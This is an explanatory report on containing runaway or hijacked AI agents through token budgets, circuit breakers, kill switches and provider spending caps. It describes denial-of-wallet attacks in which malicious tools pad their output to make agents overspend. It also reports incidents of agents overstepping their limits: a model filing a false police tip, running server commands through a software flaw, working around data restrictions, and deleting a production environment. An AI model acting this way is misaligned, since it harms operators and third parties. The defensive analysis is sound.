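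The comparison favours HiveMind because the simulated agents without it could not retry requests and stopped at the first unrecoverable error. OpenAI's official libraries already retry many refused requests. The researchers argue that agents retrying separately would send their requests at the same time and trigger the limit again, but they did not test agents that wait a random time before retrying, which is the alternative most operators already have.

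One experiment tested which parts of HiveMind mattered, using eleven agents and random errors. Without retries, seven agents died. With only a cap on simultaneous requests, nine died. Without the rule that raises concurrency slowly and cuts it sharply, one died, compared with none under the full system. In the main test, however, two of eleven agents died in the same scenario with the full system running. The concurrency rule therefore made less difference than rerunning the same software did. The benefit of retries is much clearer.

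The researchers also ran ten agents against real models on local servers. No agent failed with or without HiveMind, because those servers queue requests themselves, so the trial showed only that HiveMind adds less than 3 milliseconds per request. The researchers have not yet tested HiveMind at scale against a commercial provider with strict limits.

HiveMind hides refusals from the agents, which wait longer for an answer instead. This saves legitimate work, but it also lets a runaway loop continue, because the loop no longer gets an error that might end it. HiveMind therefore gives each agent a token budget and stops any agent that exhausts it.

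## When does a breaker trip, and what happens to the agent?

A throttled agent can repeat the same useless step all night, so the gateway also needs a rule for stopping it altogether. A complete rule stops the agent only when its consumption exceeds both a set multiple of its baseline and an absolute minimum, and stays that high for a minimum time.

### The trip rule

Let c be the number of tokens the agent used in the past minute, B its baseline per minute, k the multiple, F the minimum and D the duration in minutes. The breaker trips when, for D minutes in a row,

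c > k × B and c > F

The invoice agent's baseline of 400,000 tokens an hour is 6,667 a minute. If k is 5, F is 20,000 tokens and D is 5, the breaker trips after the agent uses more than 33,333 tokens a minute for five consecutive minutes.

The multiple adapts the rule to agents of different sizes. The minimum, as in the hourly rule above, keeps the breaker from tripping on trivial amounts. For the small agent that files support tickets, five times the baseline is only 833 tokens a minute, which a single model call can exceed. A loop that stays just under the minimum can still use 1.2 million tokens an hour, so an agent this small also needs an hourly limit.

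The five-minute duration keeps short bursts of real work from tripping the breaker. Suppose three invoices arrive together and the invoice agent works on all of them at once, making three calls a minute for each. It uses 33,750 tokens in the first minute, 47,250 in the second and 39,000 in the third, then finishes. Every minute is above the threshold, but the breaker doesn't trip because the burst lasts only three minutes. The month-end rush lasts an hour, so it would still trip the breaker.

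Some breakers react only to the speed of spending, without a baseline or duration. Fairvisor's *Circuit Breaker*, a manual page for a traffic-limiting program, describes one. The breaker estimates the past minute's spending from two one-minute windows, much as Cloudflare estimates recent requests, and trips as soon as the estimate reaches a fixed threshold. One example sets the threshold at 10,000 tokens a minute. The invoice agent exceeds that while processing a single ordinary invoice, so each agent needs its own threshold.

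The table compares four rules on the loop over the unreadable scan, which starts at 14:00 with no throttle, and on the three simultaneous invoices.

| Breaker trips above | Loop over the scan | Three invoices at once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times the baseline for five minutes | Stops at 14:10, after 315,000 tokens | Finish |
| 33,333 tokens in a minute | Stops at 14:06, after 135,000 tokens | Halt in the second minute |
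| 2 million tokens in an hour | Stops at 14:28, after 2 million tokens | Finish |
| 400 million tokens in a month | Usually still running at 15:00, after 8.6 million tokens | Finish |

The monthly cap catches a loop that the faster rules miss. The faulty scheduler described earlier, which restarts a failed task forever, uses only about 1.5 times the baseline. That is too little to ever trip the first three rules, but the monthly cap would stop it on the 29th day. An operator can run several rules together and let whichever trips first stop the agent.

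### What each minute of delay costs

A breaker acts some time after the trouble begins, and the agent keeps spending until then. If it spends at a rate r, the loss after it crosses the threshold is roughly

r × (data delay + wait for the next check + D + time to take effect) + the cost of calls in flight

Mandiant's accounting agent spent about $833 a minute. If a breaker had checked its spending every five minutes, and the agent had crossed the threshold just after a check, it would have spent about another $4,200 before the breaker acted. The average delay would be half as long, with a loss of about $2,100. The thief who used the Mexican developers' Gemini key spent about $29 a minute, so a five-minute delay would have cost about $145.

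| Total delay | Accounting agent | Stolen Gemini key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $830 | $29 |
| 5 minutes | $4,200 | $140 |
| 10 minutes | $8,300 | $290 |
| 1 hour | $50,000 (the whole loss) | $1,700 |
| 24 hours | $50,000 (the whole loss) | $41,000 |

The accounting agent's run lasted less than an hour, so billing data that arrived hours later could not have stopped it. Google Cloud warns that actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear in its reports. Its spending caps therefore rely on faster estimates based on list prices. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, says these caps trigger within minutes.

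The minimum duration adds to the delay. A five-minute minimum is harmless for the invoice agent but would have cost the accounting agent's owner another $4,200. An operator can replace the fixed duration with an allowance. The gateway then adds up everything the agent uses while it is above the threshold, and trips when the sum reaches a set amount. With an allowance of $100, the breaker would have stopped the accounting agent after about seven seconds. With an allowance of 150,000 tokens, the three invoices would still finish, since they need only 120,000 in total, and the breaker would stop the loop over the scan in its ninth minute.

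### From an alert to a killed process

Stopping the agent's model calls is only one possible response. The responses below run from the least disruptive to the most.

| Response | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Nothing | Everything |
| Throttle | Some requests | The agent and its sub-agents, more slowly |
| Remove costly tools | New calls to those tools | Model calls, other tools, and jobs that the removed tools have already started |
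| Pause | The agent's new calls through the gateway | Calls in flight, and sub-agents with their own identities |
| Revoke credentials | New calls with those credentials, including a thief's | Calls in flight, the agent's program, and any credential the operator missed |
| Kill the process | The agent's program | Sub-agents on other machines, jobs already started elsewhere, and a thief |

A more disruptive response isn't always more effective. Killing the process ends a runaway loop but doesn't stop someone who has stolen the agent's credentials, because they can use them without running the agent. AWS warns against stopping an agent without revoking its credentials, because somebody can then restart it with the same identity and permissions. When one tool causes the trouble, removing it can be enough. If the gateway withdrew the tool that reads scans, the invoice agent could still process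 invoices that arrive as text.

AI Agent Assembly, a toolkit for managing agents, lets the operator choose between two kinds of pause for an agent that reaches its daily spending cap. With "deny", the gateway blocks the agent's model calls until the next period starts, but the agent's program keeps running. With "suspend", the agent waits until someone resumes it. A denied agent may keep retrying or use tools that don't pass through the gateway, so suspension is safer when nobody knows why the agent overspent.

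Products also differ in how they treat calls already in progress. Google Cloud lets them finish and charges for them. Netlify's *Limit AI feature usage* (2026), an announcement from a web-hosting company, describes a cap that stops agent runs already under way. Letting a short model call finish costs little and may save a useful result, but an agent session can run much longer. Google's *Billing*, a guide to paying for its Gemini models, warns that agent sessions may overrun a project's spending cap.

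Sub-agents make it harder to pause an agent or take any stronger action against it. Revoking a credential they share with the parent stops them all, but sub-agents with their own credentials can keep working after the parent has stopped, spending money on results that no program will collect. The operator needs a record of which agent started which, so that the gateway can stop the whole group.

### Half-finished transactions

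Any stop can interrupt a task between two steps that belong together. Suppose the invoice agent pays a supplier and then marks the invoice as paid. If the breaker trips between the two steps, the invoice still looks unpaid, and the agent may pay it again after a restart. A common safeguard is to attach a unique number to each payment, so the payment system can recognize and ignore a repeat.

Another approach is to undo the agent's unfinished steps. Microsoft's *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting*, a tutorial for its Agent Governance Toolkit, describes a kill switch that does this as well as terminating the agent and recording the reason. In its example, an agent is submitting a code change, testing it and deploying it to a trial server, and the toolkit rolls back all three steps. The public version can't hand the work to a substitute agent, which the tutorial says requires a paid edition.

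Rolling back requires each step to have an action that reverses it. A program can cancel a scheduled payment, but it can't unsend an email. The rollback also needs access to the same systems, so it will fail if it depends on a credential that the operator has just revoked. Running the rollback under a separate identity avoids this, and that identity can have a small budget.

Killing an agent's process also erases the conversation held in it, unless the operator has saved a copy. Investigators need that copy, and it could also let the agent resume its work later.

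### Microsoft's breach detector

Microsoft's toolkit also has a breaker that trips at a multiple of a baseline. Its detector measures an agent's call rate over a sliding window, 60 seconds in the examples, and compares it with a baseline that is supplied by the operator rather than learned from the agent's history. If the rate is at least 10 times the baseline, the breaker trips and blocks the agent until an operator resets it. A rate from 2 times up to 10 times the baseline only produces a severity rating.

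The score also depends on which functions the agent calls. The toolkit assigns agents and functions to four "rings" of privilege, from Ring 0 for core system operations to Ring 3 for untrusted agents. If a Ring 3 agent calls a Ring 0 function, the detector triples the score, so 3.4 times the baseline is enough to trip the breaker.

Because the detector counts calls, it can miss heavy consumption spread over few calls, as any request counter can. The invoice agent normally makes 80 calls an hour, and the loop over the scan makes 180. That scores 2.25, far below 10, even though the hour's token consumption is more than 21 times the baseline. The tutorial's main example uses a baseline of ten calls a second, against which the accounting agent's roughly 4.2 calls a second would score 0.42 while costing $833 a minute.

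The example also stores at most 1,000 calls per agent, so the highest rate it can measure over 60 seconds is 16.7 calls a second, or 1.67 times the baseline. Under the tutorial's formula, that is too low to trip the breaker on speed alone. An operator who copies the settings has to lower the baseline or store more calls.

The toolkit's rate limits use token buckets with fixed sizes for each ring. An ordinary agent in Ring 2 can make 20 calls a second, with bursts of up to 40, and an untrusted one in Ring 3 can make 5, with bursts of up to 10. In the tutorial's combined program, the rate limiter acts first and doesn't pass refused calls to the detector, so the breaker may miss a runaway agent that is being throttled. To compensate, the program kills an agent after more than ten refusals. An agent that retries without waiting could reach eleven refusals in under a second, but a healthy agent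 could also reach eleven gradually over a long session.

Each breaker in the toolkit applies to one agent in one session. If the agent's program can open a new session by itself, that session starts with an untripped breaker, which is another reason to revoke the credential as well.

### Amazon's containment sequence

AWS recommends learning a baseline for each agent and responding automatically when the agent's behavior departs too far from it. This is guidance for building a system from Amazon's services, and the customer still has to choose the measurements and thresholds. The guidance covers consumption along with other signals, such as error rates and how much data the agent reads.

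When an alarm exceeds the chosen severity, an automated procedure takes three steps in order:

1. It saves a copy of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations.
2. It attaches a rule that denies every action to the agent's role, which is the set of permissions it works under in AWS. The role itself survives for investigators to examine.
3. It notifies other workflows that depend on the agent, so they can switch to a fallback instead of failing.

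Saving the evidence first makes sense for an agent that might be leaking data, but the agent can keep spending during the copy. AWS aims to isolate agents within minutes of detection, and at the accounting agent's rate, three minutes would cost $2,500. For an agent that spends quickly, an operator could have the gateway refuse new model calls first, then save the memory, then revoke the role. The AWS rule also doesn't cancel a key that the agent holds for an outside model provider, so the operator has to revoke that key separately.

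AWS recommends testing the whole procedure every three months and requiring approval from more than one person before an agent resumes work.

### Resets

A timed reset needs nobody on duty, but it lets the agent resume whether or not anyone has fixed the cause. Fairvisor's breaker can close by itself after a set number of minutes, without a trial request. If the threshold is $100 a minute and the breaker resets after ten minutes, an agent that spends as fast as the accounting agent would use $100 in seven seconds, wait ten minutes and start again. That comes to about $600 an hour, or $14,000 a day, so the breaker in effect becomes a rate limit.

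Fairvisor's refusal message makes this worse by telling the blocked program to retry after one second, no matter how long the breaker will stay open. A program that follows this instruction would send about 600 useless requests in ten minutes.

A runaway agent's trial requests usually succeed, so a better trial measures what the agent consumes. After a trip, the gateway could let the invoice agent process one invoice with a budget of 80,000 tokens, twice the usual amount, and reset the breaker only if the agent finishes within that budget. An agent stuck on the unreadable scan would exhaust the budget on its 13th call. A thief could pass the same test by keeping the first few requests small, so the test doesn't replace a check on who is using the credential.

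Requiring human approval lets someone find the cause before the agent restarts, but the agent sits idle until they do. That person also has to know what the reset changes. In Microsoft's toolkit, it erases the recent calls that tripped the breaker, so any remaining fault has to build up a new count before the breaker trips again. Lifting a Google Cloud cap by hand is riskier, because the cap won't trigger again that month unless the person also raises its amount. Someone who lifts it on the 3rd to restart one useful job could leave the project without a working cap for four weeks.

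### Spending caps from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The caps that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their customers are fixed amounts of money, not learned baselines. Google also has a tool that learns a baseline, which Nambi's July 2026 announcement describes as a seasonal model of a project's daily costs for each service. It alerts the customer to unusual spending and lists the three billing items that contribute most. The tool only sends alerts, and the cap that stops spending is separate and doesn't use the baseline.

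OpenAI lets a customer set a monthly spending limit for an organization or project, and choose whether reaching it sends an alert or blocks requests. A block lasts until the customer raises or removes the limit, or the next month begins, and spending can slightly exceed the limit before the block takes effect. OpenAI also sets its ordinary rate limits by organization and project, not by user. An operator who wants to cap a single agent on OpenAI therefore has to put it in its own project. The same applies to Google Cloud, where each cap covers one service in one project.

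Anthropic returns different errors for different caps. When a customer reaches a spending limit it set for itself, Anthropic returns error 400, which marks the request as invalid, and says when access will resume. OpenAI returns 429, the same number it uses for an ordinary rate limit, with a code that identifies the spending limit.

Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes how an administrator can cap each developer's spending by the day, week or month when a company's developers share one credential. A developer who exceeds any cap is blocked until it resets or someone raises it. In one example, contractors have a daily cap of $100, so a contractor's runaway agent can spend about $100 before the cap stops it, instead of everything left in a monthly budget. The count restarts at midnight UTC, so an agent that runs past midnight could spend another $100.

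The gateway checks the developer's total before each request and adds the cost afterwards. If a program cancels a reply partway through, the gateway charges an estimate for the text already sent, which closes one of the gaps Khan found in usage reports. It also assigns a default price to models it doesn't recognize, so none of them count as free. Developers who use Claude Code get warnings at 75 and 95 percent of their cap.

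By default, if the spending database doesn't respond within two seconds, the gateway logs a warning and lets the request through, so the cap isn't enforced. Administrators can set the gateway to refuse requests instead, but then a database failure stops every developer's work. Refusing is usually safer for agents that run unattended, since nobody may be there to read the warning.

When a Gemini customer's prepaid balance reaches zero, according to Google's guide, every key in every project on the billing account stops working at once, so one runaway agent can halt all the others. Processing delays can still push the balance below zero. Customers can turn on automatic refills, which avoid interruptions but give a runaway agent more money to spend, and can separately cap the total refilled each month.

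### Limits that rose during an attack

Google also sets a monthly maximum for each billing account. Its guide lists $250 for Tier 1, $2,000 for Tier 2 and $20,000 to $100,000 or more for Tier 3. In March, Stephen and Babar (2026) announced in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* that Google would automatically move customers to the next tier, and raise their maximum, as their usage and payment history grew. An account can reach Tier 3 once it has paid $1,000 and 30 days have passed since its first payment.

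An attacker's spending can help an account qualify for a higher tier. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that an attacker found the public address of an application that Jesse Davies, an Australian AI consultant, had published months earlier, and sent more than 60,000 requests through it. When the account's spending passed $1,000 during the attack, Google moved it from Tier 2 to Tier 3 without notifying Davies. The bill reached A$25,672.86, or about US$18,400.

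Davies had a budget of A$10, but it only sent alerts. The first arrived the next morning, after Google had charged A$10,000 to Davies's card, and another A$15,000 in charges came through while Davies was talking to Google's support staff. Google appears to have waived the bill, and the bank credited the payments that had gone through.

*Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* (Johnson, 2026) describes similar cases. One customer believed that a cap would stop any bill above $250, but Google said such a cap could rise to $100,000 without the customer doing anything. Rod Danan, who runs an interview-preparation company, had never paid more than $50 a month. In March, he received an alert for a $3,000 charge and shut off access minutes later, but the total had already reached $10,138. Google reimbursed both customers who spoke on the record, but kept its policy of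 raising the limits automatically.

Automatic tiers have the same flaw as a baseline that learns from an attack, because heavy spending raises the limit on further spending. A cap that the customer sets for a project avoids this flaw because, according to Stephen and Babar, it stays the same until the customer changes it, even if the tier changes. But the cap takes effect after a delay of about ten minutes, and the customer pays for anything used in the meantime. Danan saw another $5,000 in charges arrive within five minutes. If the attacker was really spending at that rate, ten minutes would have cost about $10,000, nearly the whole loss.

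## How well do these controls contain runaway and hostile use?

In the main published experiment, consumption limits stopped every recorded attack, usually after a few calls and at a cost of cents. All the attacks came from malicious tools that made an agent consume more than its task needed. The experiment didn't cover stolen credentials, which caused the largest losses described above. Some harmful actions also consume too little for any such limit to catch.

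### Malicious tools in DoW-Bench

Zhang and colleagues built a test system called DoW-Bench, where DoW stands for "denial of wallet". The attacker controls one tool that the agent already uses, and needs no access to the victim's credentials. The tool returns text that looks relevant but is longer than necessary and encourages another call. In one example, a search tool returns 200 partial matches and a suggestion to continue on page 2. Because the text stays in the conversation, the victim pays for it again with every later model call.

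The study covered 243 sessions on six families of models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large. Each session started with an empty history, and some contained no attack. Each of the six types of attack mainly lengthened the prompts, lengthened the replies or increased the number of calls. The measure of amplification was the ratio described earlier, total tokens read divided by tokens in the first prompt.

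An agent that resends its history has a high ratio even when nothing is wrong. In five of the six families, the median harmless session had a ratio between 24 and 55. With GPT-4o, the median was 36 for harmless sessions and 5,778 for the most direct attack. The maximum of 14,293 mentioned earlier came from the same attack on Mistral Large. But with Llama 3.3, the direct attack had a median of 40, slightly below the harmless median of 42, because every run ended within two turns.

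An operator can't rely on the model to end an attack. In eleven runs of another attack on Llama 3.3, the median ratio was 1, meaning most sessions ended after a single call, but in one run it exceeded 2,400.

Zhang and colleagues compared costs across 78 sessions with known prices, 69 of them attacks and nine harmless. The median attack cost 72 cents and the median harmless session 1.4 cents. Fifty-one of the attacks cost more than 10 cents, which is four times the cost of the most expensive harmless session.

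### Four limits before each call

The researchers then tested limits on prompt size, growth, tool calls and spending. The program that runs the agent checks these limits before it sends the next prompt, and each limit has a strict, a moderate and a relaxed setting.

| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt size: tokens in one call | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Prompt size: tokens in the session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
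| Growth: tokens added since the last prompt | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Growth: multiple of the first prompt | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Tool calls: rounds in a row | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls: calls in one round | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tool calls: calls in the session | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Spending in the session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

For the growth rule, let p₁ be the number of tokens in the session's first prompt and g the number added since the previous prompt. The rule stops the agent if

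g > A, or if g > m × p₁ and g > 2,000

A is the fixed limit on growth, and m is the multiple of the first prompt. The 2,000-token minimum stops ordinary growth after a very short first prompt from triggering the rule. The rule compares growth with the same session's first prompt, so it needs no history and works for a new agent.

The invoice agent's first prompt has 3,000 tokens, so the growth rule's moderate setting would allow a tool to add up to 9,000 tokens at once. The loop over the unreadable scan adds only 500 tokens a call and wouldn't trigger the rule at any setting. The moderate limit on prompt tokens in a session would stop that loop at its tenth call and still allow an ordinary invoice, for which the agent reads 38,000 tokens. The moderate limit of five tool rounds in a row would stop the loop sooner, but it would also stop every ordinary invoice, which needs seven rounds.

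### Replays and live tests

Zhang and colleagues first applied the limits to recordings of 41 attacks that lasted more than one turn, and worked out when each attack would have ended. The limits would have stopped all 41 at all three settings.

The victim still pays for whatever the agent used before the stop. At the moderate setting, on one recording of each type of attack, that came to between 1 and 13 cents. Removing only the growth rule made five of the six attacks last two to four turns longer and cost 4.2 to 14.7 times as much. The cost of the sixth, which spread its calls over several tools, did not change. Removing any other single limit changed nothing, because another limit had already stopped the attack.

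Of the four rules, the growth rule matters most for stopping attacks quickly, but the other three stopped all six attacks without it, at a cost of 10 to 15 cents each. Even a single fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens stopped them, at turn 4.7 on average, after 26 percent of the attack's cost had been incurred. A slightly modified growth rule acted at turn 2.3, after 5 percent. The original growth rule triggered on 2 of 1,050 harmless runs.

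An attacker who knows the thresholds might avoid the growth rule, so the researchers built seven sequences with full knowledge of the moderate settings. Six of them never triggered the growth rule, but one of the other limits stopped each of these before it cost more than 10.5 cents.

In live tests, the limits stopped 23 of 25 attacks before the next model call. A provider's cap on request size stopped the other two before the limits took effect. In a second live system, the limits stopped all ten attacks and let all 20 harmless four-step tasks finish. The checks added only a few millionths of a second of delay.

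The replays are weaker evidence than the live tests because a recorded attacker can't respond to being stopped. The samples are also small. Stopping ten attacks out of ten is consistent with missing as many as one in four, and the cost comparison includes only nine harmless sessions. The researchers have withheld their code and data to prevent misuse, so nobody else can rerun the experiment exactly. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and newer models may respond differently to such tools.

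The dollar amounts were low partly because the researchers capped turns and budget in their live runs. In one run without the four limits, two simultaneous attack sessions spent 11.6 cents a minute, enough to use up $10 in 86 minutes. The thief with the Mexican developers' Gemini key spent about $29 a minute. Like any cap inside the agent's own program, the four limits wouldn't have slowed that thief.

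Summarizing older tool results can also reduce the cost of padded tool output, without stopping the agent. In a separate experiment with two model providers, Zhang and colleagues used a rule-based program to replace older tool results with short summaries. When tools returned padded text, keeping the full results cost 21 percent more than keeping summaries with one provider and 30 percent more with the other. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents with summaries completed 11 of 12 with one provider and 10 of 12 with the other, while agents whose older results had been deleted completed only 2 of 12 with each.

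### Budgets set from past runs

None of those four limits is based on the agent's own past behavior. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sets token budgets from previous harmless runs, which is closer to the learned limits described earlier.

Their system divides each task into fixed steps. When the agent finishes a step, the controlling program checks the business's own records instead of trusting the agent's claim of success. The next step can receive a budget only after this check passes. Each step gets its ordinary budget once, and the agent can't get another by retrying or restarting.

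To estimate how much a step may need, the system takes the most demanding step from each past task and finds the 95th percentile of those figures. It then adjusts this estimate according to how far some past tasks differed from an estimate based on the others. The budget is

1.02 × the larger of the adjusted estimate and the maximum cost of the step's first call, in tokens

At the level of caution Chen and colleagues chose, the adjustment needs at least 19 past tasks. One of their five test areas had only three past tasks, but it contributed just three of the 127 test tasks.

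A gateway reserves the maximum cost of each call and corrects the figure afterwards, as Khan's program does. If a step runs out of budget or gets stuck, the agent may use a recovery pool of 10 percent of the task's total token cap. The agent can attempt recovery at most three times per task, and the pool never refills.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on simulated work such as airline and retail customer service. They compared it with an agent that followed the same steps but had no budgets, progress verification or recovery pool. The table gives average tokens per task for one of the two models, Qwen3.8-Flash, under the strongest version of each attack.

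| Attack | Tokens without the system | Tokens with it | Extra tokens prevented | Change in share of tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One oversized tool result | 913,000 | 211,000 | 96% | 3 points lower |
| Repeated padding that stays in the conversation | 275,000 | 213,000 | 65% | 14 points lower |
| Repeated false errors | 218,000 | 207,000 | 30% | 5 points higher |

The system reduced total consumption by 76.9, 22.5 and 5.1 percent respectively. Those figures understate its effect because each task used about 180,000 tokens even without an attack. The table therefore also gives the share of the extra tokens that the system prevented. The reductions in total consumption were similar for the second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at roughly 74, 14 and 8 percent. On harmless tasks, the system changed the two models' total token use by less than 2 percent, and neither model completed fewer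 tasks overall.

The smallest reduction was for repeated errors, although retry loops were the most common cause of overspending in Khan's catalogue. The researchers sent at most four false errors per task, which raised consumption by only about a fifth in the agent without budgets. A real runaway loop can repeat a failing step thousands of times, in which case a firm budget would make a much bigger difference.

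A budget limits how much an attacker can make the victim pay, but an attacker who exhausts the budget can still prevent the agent from finishing its work. Without the recovery pool, the agent with budgets completed only 21 to 31 percent of attacked tasks, depending on the type of attack. With the pool, it completed 55 to 64 percent.

Chen and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the gateway and that every call passes through it. In their design, the operator's platform holds the credentials for the model provider, so the budgets would still limit an attacker who took over the agent, but not one who stole the platform's credentials.

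### Forcepoint's simulation

According to SC Media, the security company Forcepoint simulated a research agent that read a poisoned source, which kept suggesting more topics to investigate. Without limits, the agent made 500 tool calls at a cost of $10. With a call budget, a limit on how deeply it could follow related topics and a circuit breaker, it made one call for 2 cents.

The difference is weak evidence of how much a real attack would cost, because Forcepoint chose both the maximum of 500 calls and the price of 2 cents per call that produce the $10 figure. Jyotika Singh, the Forcepoint researcher, told SC Media that a live agent without a cap could spend far more. Forcepoint also simulated the tool lookup and had not seen this attack in the real world. An agent that stops after one call may also be unable to finish a legitimate research task, and SC Media doesn't mention a test of that.

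Forcepoint has a commercial interest in the result. Hale (2026), in *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*, describes Forcepoint as a data security company, and Forcepoint recommends that businesses use circuit breakers. The simulation usefully illustrates how these breakers work, but the experiments by Zhang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues are better evidence of how effective they are.

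### Use that stays below the threshold

A limit set at a multiple of normal use permits any use below that multiple. If the gateway throttles the invoice agent at twice its baseline of 400,000 tokens an hour, a thief could use up to another 400,000 an hour, or 288 million over thirty days of continuous use.

As with slow growth, the backstop is an absolute limit. With a monthly cap of 400 million tokens, the agent and the thief would reach the cap after about 21 days, when the thief had used 200 million. More generally, if unauthorized use keeps total consumption just below k times the baseline and the cap is C, the amount lost before the cap takes effect is

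C × (k − 1)/k

A lower cap reduces the loss. The agent's normal work takes 288 million tokens a month, so a cap of 320 million would allow that work and trip after 17 days of this theft, with 160 million tokens lost. However, a cap so close to normal use leaves little room for a busy month. Unauthorized use small enough to fit under the cap alongside normal work would never trip it, so the operator also has to check what the agent was doing.

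Volume is an even poorer guide for someone outside the company. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how outside observers might detect AI systems operating beyond human control. It concludes that the volume of traffic to model providers "is not a reliable signal" by itself, because so much legitimate software work produces the same traffic. An operator who counts each agent separately has much better information, but still has trouble telling legitimate from unauthorized use when the two look alike.

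### Harm that needs no volume

Some harmful actions consume no more resources than an ordinary task. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

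The tip never reached the police. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them, almost twelve weeks after the model submitted it, and later found it in the site's records, marked as spam. Filling in one form takes very few calls, so a limit on requests, tokens or money would not have stopped the model.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, or worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, but a single action can do far more damage. Bollinger and colleagues cite a December 2025 incident in which an AWS programming agent, given a routine bug to fix, deleted and rebuilt a production environment, causing a 13-hour outage.

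Agents deleted data or code in many of the incidents Cyera counted, and a deletion can take just one command. A consumption breaker that trips afterwards can't restore what was deleted. For actions like these, an operator needs controls on what the agent may do, such as narrow permissions or a person's approval before it deletes anything important.

### Safeguards in public tool servers

Limits that work in tests help only if someone installs them. Zhang and colleagues looked for such safeguards in public code for tool servers, the programs that give agents access to tools. They searched for projects that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for providing this access, and collected code up to 30 March 2026. Of 4,535 candidate repositories, 3,830 contained code they could scan.

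The researchers searched this code for signs of limits on tokens, request rates, steps or tool calls, and spending. They found at least one of these four kinds of safeguard in 71 repositories, or 1.9 percent. Sixty-seven of these had only one kind, four had two or three, and none had all four.

A person checked 20 repositories where the scan had detected a safeguard and 20 where it had not, and agreed with the scan every time. The researchers also searched more closely through 80 repositories where the scan had found nothing. Three contained possible rate limits, but the researchers did not count them because they were general controls on the pace of requests.

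Zhang and colleagues argue that limits belong in the program that runs the agent, because a malicious tool can't be trusted to restrain itself, but the scan didn't cover those programs. It also missed limits that operators set in gateways, private code or their accounts with model providers. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that 98 percent of agents run without limits. An operator can conclude that a tool server downloaded from a public repository will probably not limit an agent's consumption.

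## How often do they stop legitimate work?

The rate of wrongful stops depends on the limit and on how closely the work resembles what its designer expected. Zhang and colleagues tested limits on harmless work and found that one stopped none of 1,050 short runs, while another stopped all 60 longer runs. Even a low rate produces many wrongful stops when a gateway checks hundreds of agents every hour.

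### Why honest consumption spikes

Consumption often jumps when nothing is wrong. The table gives six causes, with invented figures for the invoice agent. The gateway throttles the agent at twice its baseline of 400,000 tokens an hour and trips the breaker at five times the baseline.

| Cause | What happens in the hour | Tokens | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-end | Sixty invoices arrive instead of ten | 2.4 million | 6 |
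| Incident response | A payment system fails, and the agent also rechecks 100 payments at 10,000 tokens each | 1.4 million | 3.5 |
| New task | The agent also answers 30 suppliers' emails at 20,000 tokens each | 1 million | 2.5 |
| Changed prompt | The operator adds a 10,000-token policy to the opening prompt, and all 80 calls read it | 1.2 million | 3 |
| Changed model | The new model writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning in each call | 880,000 | 2.2 |
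| Parallel sub-agents | Six sub-agents clear six hours of waiting invoices in one hour | 2.4 million | 6 |

The gateway would throttle the agent in all six cases, and the breaker could trip in two of them. If one agent worked through the same sixty invoices over six hours instead of using sub-agents, it would use the same 2.4 million tokens without exceeding its baseline.

A month-end rush is temporary, but a new task, prompt or model can raise an agent's consumption permanently. After such a change, the gateway throttles the agent hour after hour until the baseline adjusts to the new level or somebody changes it. Incidents raise consumption only briefly, but throttling during one is badly timed because the agent needs the most tokens when people most need its help.

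The token count alone can't distinguish these hours from a theft of the same size. Canale and Soulis (2026) had a similar problem in *Detecting Shadow AI*, when they tried to find unapproved agents on office computers. They tested two rules based only on program behavior, such as whether a program held a connection open while running commands. Both rules flagged every harmless program they had built to behave like an agent. Checking which outside service each program contacted separated the agents from the harmless programs. Their test was small and did not involve consumption, but a gateway that only measures token counts has even less information.

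### Tasks that keep getting longer

An agent can also outgrow its baseline because people give it longer tasks as models become able to finish them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, track this ability for METR using the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On METR's tasks, which are largely software work, the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

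The rate of growth is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

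If an agent's tasks lengthened as fast as the horizon, they would be 1.8 times as long after three months and ten times as long after a year. Consumption per task can grow faster than task length, because an agent that resends its history with each call processes every earlier step again. If the invoice agent needed sixteen calls per invoice instead of eight, its tokens per invoice would rise from 40,000 to 112,000, a factor of 2.8. A budget set at twice the old figure would then stop every invoice.

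The horizon measures what models can do, and an agent that only files support tickets may use no more this year than last. But some people's use is growing this fast. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. At the 90th percentile, daily use was $23,000, up 105 percent.

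If a researcher's use grew 62 percent a month, it would pass five times a frozen baseline in the fourth month. At 105 percent a month, it would pass twice the baseline within one month. These growth rates describe percentiles of a group, so they don't show how fast any one person's use grew, and one researcher may run many agents. They still suggest that a baseline from last quarter is out of date for a team whose use is growing fast.

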